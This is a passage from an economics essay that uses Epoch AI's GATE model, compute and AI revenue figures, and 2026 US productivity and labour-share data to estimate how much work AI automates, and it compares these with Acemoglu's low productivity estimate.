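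The conversion from money to tasks matters more. World output in *GATE* is $110 trillion a year, and 0.1% of that is $110 billion. At Davidson's rate of $0.5 trillion for each 1% of cognitive tasks, this spending corresponds to 0.2% of cognitive tasks. Epoch AI's method gives 10% for the same spending, about fifty times as much, because very little is spent in *GATE* on a task that computers do in abundance.

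Both methods also start from what people pay for, which measures use rather than capability. In *GATE* the difference doesn't matter, because the planner immediately uses every profitable capability.

### Repeating the calculation with 2026 spending

Epoch AI doesn't publish the steps behind its 10%, but the equations in *GATE* allow a reconstruction. If compute earns what it adds to output, then

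compute's share of output = (1 − α) × M/(M + H)

M = ∫ N(i)^ρ di, over the automated tasks

H = (1 − f) × (L/(1 − f))^ρ

N(i) is the number of digital workers on task i, L is the human labour force of 3.6 billion, and f is the automated share. The weight of physical capital in production, α, is 0.35 by default. The parameter ρ, which sets how strongly low output on some tasks limits total output, is −0.65 by default. The planner divides compute between tasks to maximise output.

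With f at 10% and the default supply of 10^28 FLOP a year for running AI, a typical automated task has almost 9,000 times as much labour as a human one. Each automated task then earns about 0.3% of what a human task earns, and compute receives only 0.02% of world output. Under these defaults, spending 0.1% of world output on compute implies an f of 17%, compared with Epoch AI's 10%. A supply of 10^27 FLOP a year gives 10%, and may be closer to what Epoch AI used for the 2000s.

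Nvidia's sales are the nearest figure for current spending on computing. The company took in $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Q3 Earnings*. Four such quarters would total $463 billion, or about 0.4% of world output if output has grown 3% a year since the start of the simulation. Total spending on computing is higher because it also includes buildings, power and other companies' chips.

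| Spending on computing, as a share of world output | 10^27 FLOP a year | 10^28 | 10^29 | 10^30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Epoch AI's figure for the 2000s) | 10% | 17% | 25% | 34% |
| 0.18% (*GATE*'s default for 2025, $200 billion) | 13% | 20% | 29% | 37% |
| 0.4% (Nvidia's sales in late 2026) | 17% | 25% | 33% | 42% |

The inferred share rises with the supply of compute as well as with spending. Cheaper compute should reduce spending on automated tasks, so if spending rises anyway, the model implies that a wider range of tasks is automated. If physical compute has grown 2.6-fold a year since the start of 2025 and algorithmic efficiency has grown between 1.7-fold and sixfold a year, the supply is now between 10^29 and a little over 10^30 effective FLOP a year. The inferred share is then roughly 35% to 45%.

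That figure is almost certainly too high, because much of today's spending is based on what investors expect AI to do later. In *GATE*'s default simulation, for example, the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output, while the automatable share is still 10%. The formula would give a share of about 50% for that level of spending. Spending on computing may have been a reasonable guide in the 2000s, when companies bought computers mostly for immediate use, but it is a poor one during an investment boom.

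Davidson's method avoids this problem by using what customers pay for AI. Frontier AI companies' combined revenue of about $20 billion in late 2025 converts to 0.04% of cognitive tasks. This estimate is too low for the opposite reason, because the method counts cheap automation at its price instead of the value of the labour it replaces.

### How fast GATE's economy grows

In Potlogea and Ho's *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), the simulated economy can grow by more than 20% a year under default settings once AI has automated 30% of tasks. Growth passes 30% a year, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth, when the share is somewhere between 50% and 70%. In the announcement of *GATE*, Epoch AI gives a range for growth of 2 to 20 times the historical average of about 3% a year, or 6% to 60%.

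In *GATE*, the human workforce grows by only 0.25% a year, while the number of digital workers grows with better chips, better algorithms and new chip factories. Once AI can do every task, doubling both compute and physical capital doubles output, and the extra output can be invested in doubling them again.

Before that point, human tasks still hold output back, and growth comes mainly from moving tasks out of that group. If AI labour is already plentiful in the automated tasks and physical capital stays the same, the equations in *GATE* give

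growth ≈ 1.65 × (yearly rise in f)/(1 − f)

where 1.65 follows from the default α and ρ. At a share of 30%, a rise of 10 percentage points a year produces growth of 24%, which is close to the simulation's result. A rise of 1 point a year produces only 2.4%. The growth that Potlogea and Ho report at 30% automation therefore depends on how fast the share is rising. In the simulation it rises quickly, partly because the planner spends more than fifty times Nvidia's current yearly sales.

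Potlogea and Ho don't believe the model's short-term forecasts. They call its default prediction of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and they can't fully explain why the model's planner invests so much more than real investors do. To slow the model down, they added three frictions: developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors see a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks, and displaced workers can't move to other tasks. The first two cut first-year investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. With all three, growth was 12% a year when 40% of tasks were automated, and it still became explosive around full automation.

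This makes the acceleration robust to those frictions, but the model is wrong about present-day investment by a factor of at least thirty. Its growth rates follow from assuming that the share rises rapidly, so they are not evidence that it will.

### The American economy in 2026

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In that quarter alone, it grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, with output up 3.7% and hours up 0.1%. The Tribune reports in *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) that productivity has grown 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019.

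AI can't account for all of that 0.7-point improvement, which began three years before ChatGPT. Indeed Hiring Lab's *Q2 Productivity and Costs Release* (2026) lists early effects of AI as one possible cause, alongside other efficiency gains and a better allocation of workers. Even if AI caused all of it, the growth formula implies that the automated share would rise by only about 0.4 points a year from 10%. On *GATE*'s default line, twelvefold yearly growth in effective compute raises the share by 16 points a year.

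Ordinary growth doesn't yet refute that line, because the central estimate of the frontier is just below the level at which new automation starts. But if compute kept growing at this pace for a few more years and productivity growth stayed near 2%, that would be a serious problem for the default settings.

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, and business spending on equipment rose at a rate of 21.8%. Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) attributes the upward revision of the growth figure to consumer spending and business investment, mostly related to AI. A new data centre counts towards output when a company builds it, even if its machines never replace a worker, so the 4.3% figure is better evidence that companies are investing in AI than that AI is automating work.

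The figure is also provisional. The first estimate was 3.4%, and the revision came largely from new data on software prices, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). The 0.9-point revision is larger than the total improvement in productivity growth since 2019, so an AI effect on this scale would show up only in averages over several years.

The fall in labour's share of income looks more dramatic, but it began decades ago. The share fell to 53.0% of output in the nonfarm business sector, the lowest since the series began in 1947. By a broader measure, pay and benefits were 49.6% of all domestic income, and 2026 may be the first year since 1929 that they make up less than half. Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy* traces the decline to a peak of about 58% in 1970, and lists globalisation, weaker unions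 and the rise of very large firms among its causes. Profits have meanwhile risen to a record 13.2% of domestic income, from an average of 9% in the year before the pandemic.

The labour share isn't a clear sign of partial automation in *GATE* either. At the default compute supply, it falls only from 65% of output when AI does no tasks to 64% when AI does 30% of them, because the automated tasks become so cheap. It falls steeply only when few human tasks remain or compute is scarce enough to stay expensive. High profits at Nvidia and other suppliers could lower it sooner, but *GATE* doesn't model companies with market power.

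### Acemoglu's estimate and the replies to it

Merali's forecasts for the whole economy adapted a calculation from Acemoglu (2025), *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over ten years. The calculation uses a version of Hulten's theorem, in which a technology's effect on total productivity is the share of activity it affects multiplied by the average cost saving there. With Acemoglu's values for the tasks exposed, the fraction worth automating and the labour saved, AI affects 4.6% of tasks, and the total saving is equivalent to fully automating about 1.2% of tasks.

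Acemoglu's estimate of a 0.7% gain over a decade is 0.07% a year, a tenth of the recent improvement in productivity growth. The 2026 data therefore can't confirm his estimate, but they don't rule it out, since the improvement may have other causes.

Compute doesn't appear in the calculation. The inputs describe what AI could do, and what it cost, at the time of the underlying studies, and better models could raise all three:

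| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| AI saves 90% of the labour instead of 27% | 2.3% |
| All exposed tasks are worth automating | 3.1% |
| All tasks are exposed | 3.5% |
| All three | 51% |

The last figure is illustrative, because the theorem is reliable only for small changes. But the table shows that a rising automatable share isn't enough to overturn Acemoglu's conclusion. If AI could help with every task in the economy while the other inputs stayed the same, the gain would still be just 3.5%. For forecasts of rapid growth to be right, AI must do most of the labour in each task and be cheap enough to use almost everywhere.

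Some replies to Acemoglu change one or two of his inputs. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) keeps his framework but uses newer studies of exposure and cost savings. It counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. The blog post *AI Economics* (2026) explains that Anthropic's productivity estimate covers a similar share of the wage bill to Acemoglu's, 18–20%, but uses speed-ups of 9 to 12 times. The estimate also counts all of these tasks as worth automating, because people already use Claude for them. In Acemoglu's formula, those two changes would raise the productivity gain to about 10%. However, the speed-ups come from tasks that people chose to bring to Claude, and are probably smaller on other tasks.

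*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important channels. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* notes that he does exclude some uses, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. In the same article, Acemoglu calls a gain of 0.5% in ten years better than nothing but disappointing compared with the industry's promises.

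Potlogea and Ho say economists who expect little from AI are too confident. They argue that a standard growth model with a realistic account of AI development produces large accelerations more often than not, so nobody should put the chance of 30% yearly growth this century below 1% or above 99%. Their results show that it is a strong assumption for a ten-year forecast that the list of exposed tasks will stay fixed. Acemoglu's estimate is more useful as a measure of what the AI of 2023 could add than as a forecast for systems trained with thousands of times more effective compute.

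### Capable AI and ordinary productivity growth

The workplace tests suggest that AI can do 25% to 50% of all tasks, if average success counts as automation. Even the lower figure is hard to square with the productivity data. Suppose the automated share had risen from *GATE*'s initial 10% to 25%, with unlimited AI labour in those tasks and the same physical capital. The effect on output would depend on how strongly tasks hold each other back and on whether displaced workers can move:

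| Bottlenecks between tasks | Workers move freely | Workers can't move |
|---|---|---|
| *GATE*'s default (ρ = −0.65) | 35% more output | 20% more |
| Strongest that *GATE* allows (ρ = −5) | 15% more | 2% more |

By comparison, an extra 0.7 percentage points of productivity growth in each of the last three years adds up to about 2%, and AI may have caused only part of that.

One explanation is slow adoption. If full use of today's AI would raise output by 35%, a gain of 2% means firms have realised about a seventeenth of the potential. That is plausible early in adoption, since firms have to redesign jobs, connect AI to their records and decide who is responsible for mistakes. If this explanation is right, productivity should rise sharply at firms that have reorganised around AI and keep rising for years after they adopt it, while other firms in the same industry see little change.

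A large automated share could also go unseen in national totals because of strong bottlenecks, but the table shows that this happens only if workers cannot move out of their old tasks. In that case, the price of automated services should fall steeply while their volume grows rapidly, and spending should shift towards work that only people can do. These changes would appear in price and employment data for translation, customer support and programming before national totals.

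AI may instead be taking over tasks of little value. For this to explain a gain of 2%, the extra 15% of tasks would have to be worth about a fifteenth as much as the average task. METR's survey offers some evidence for this, since its respondents reported much larger gains in speed than in the value of their work. AI companies could test this by matching their usage logs to the wages of the people who normally do each task. They would also have to separate work that AI replaces from work that nobody would have done without it.

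The remaining explanation is that the tests overstate the share. An AI system may answer a prepared question well and still be too unreliable for a firm to hand over the job. Firms would then try AI, spend many hours checking its work and return some tasks to people. Records of those hours, and of how many tasks run for months without human help, would measure the automated share more directly than revenue or test scores.

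Slow adoption and an overstated estimate of the share of tasks AI can automate are the hardest to tell apart, because in both cases firms hand over few tasks to AI. If adoption is the constraint, a firm that keeps using the same model should continue to become more productive as it reorganises. If the model isn't good enough, the gains should soon level off and resume only when the firm switches to a better one.
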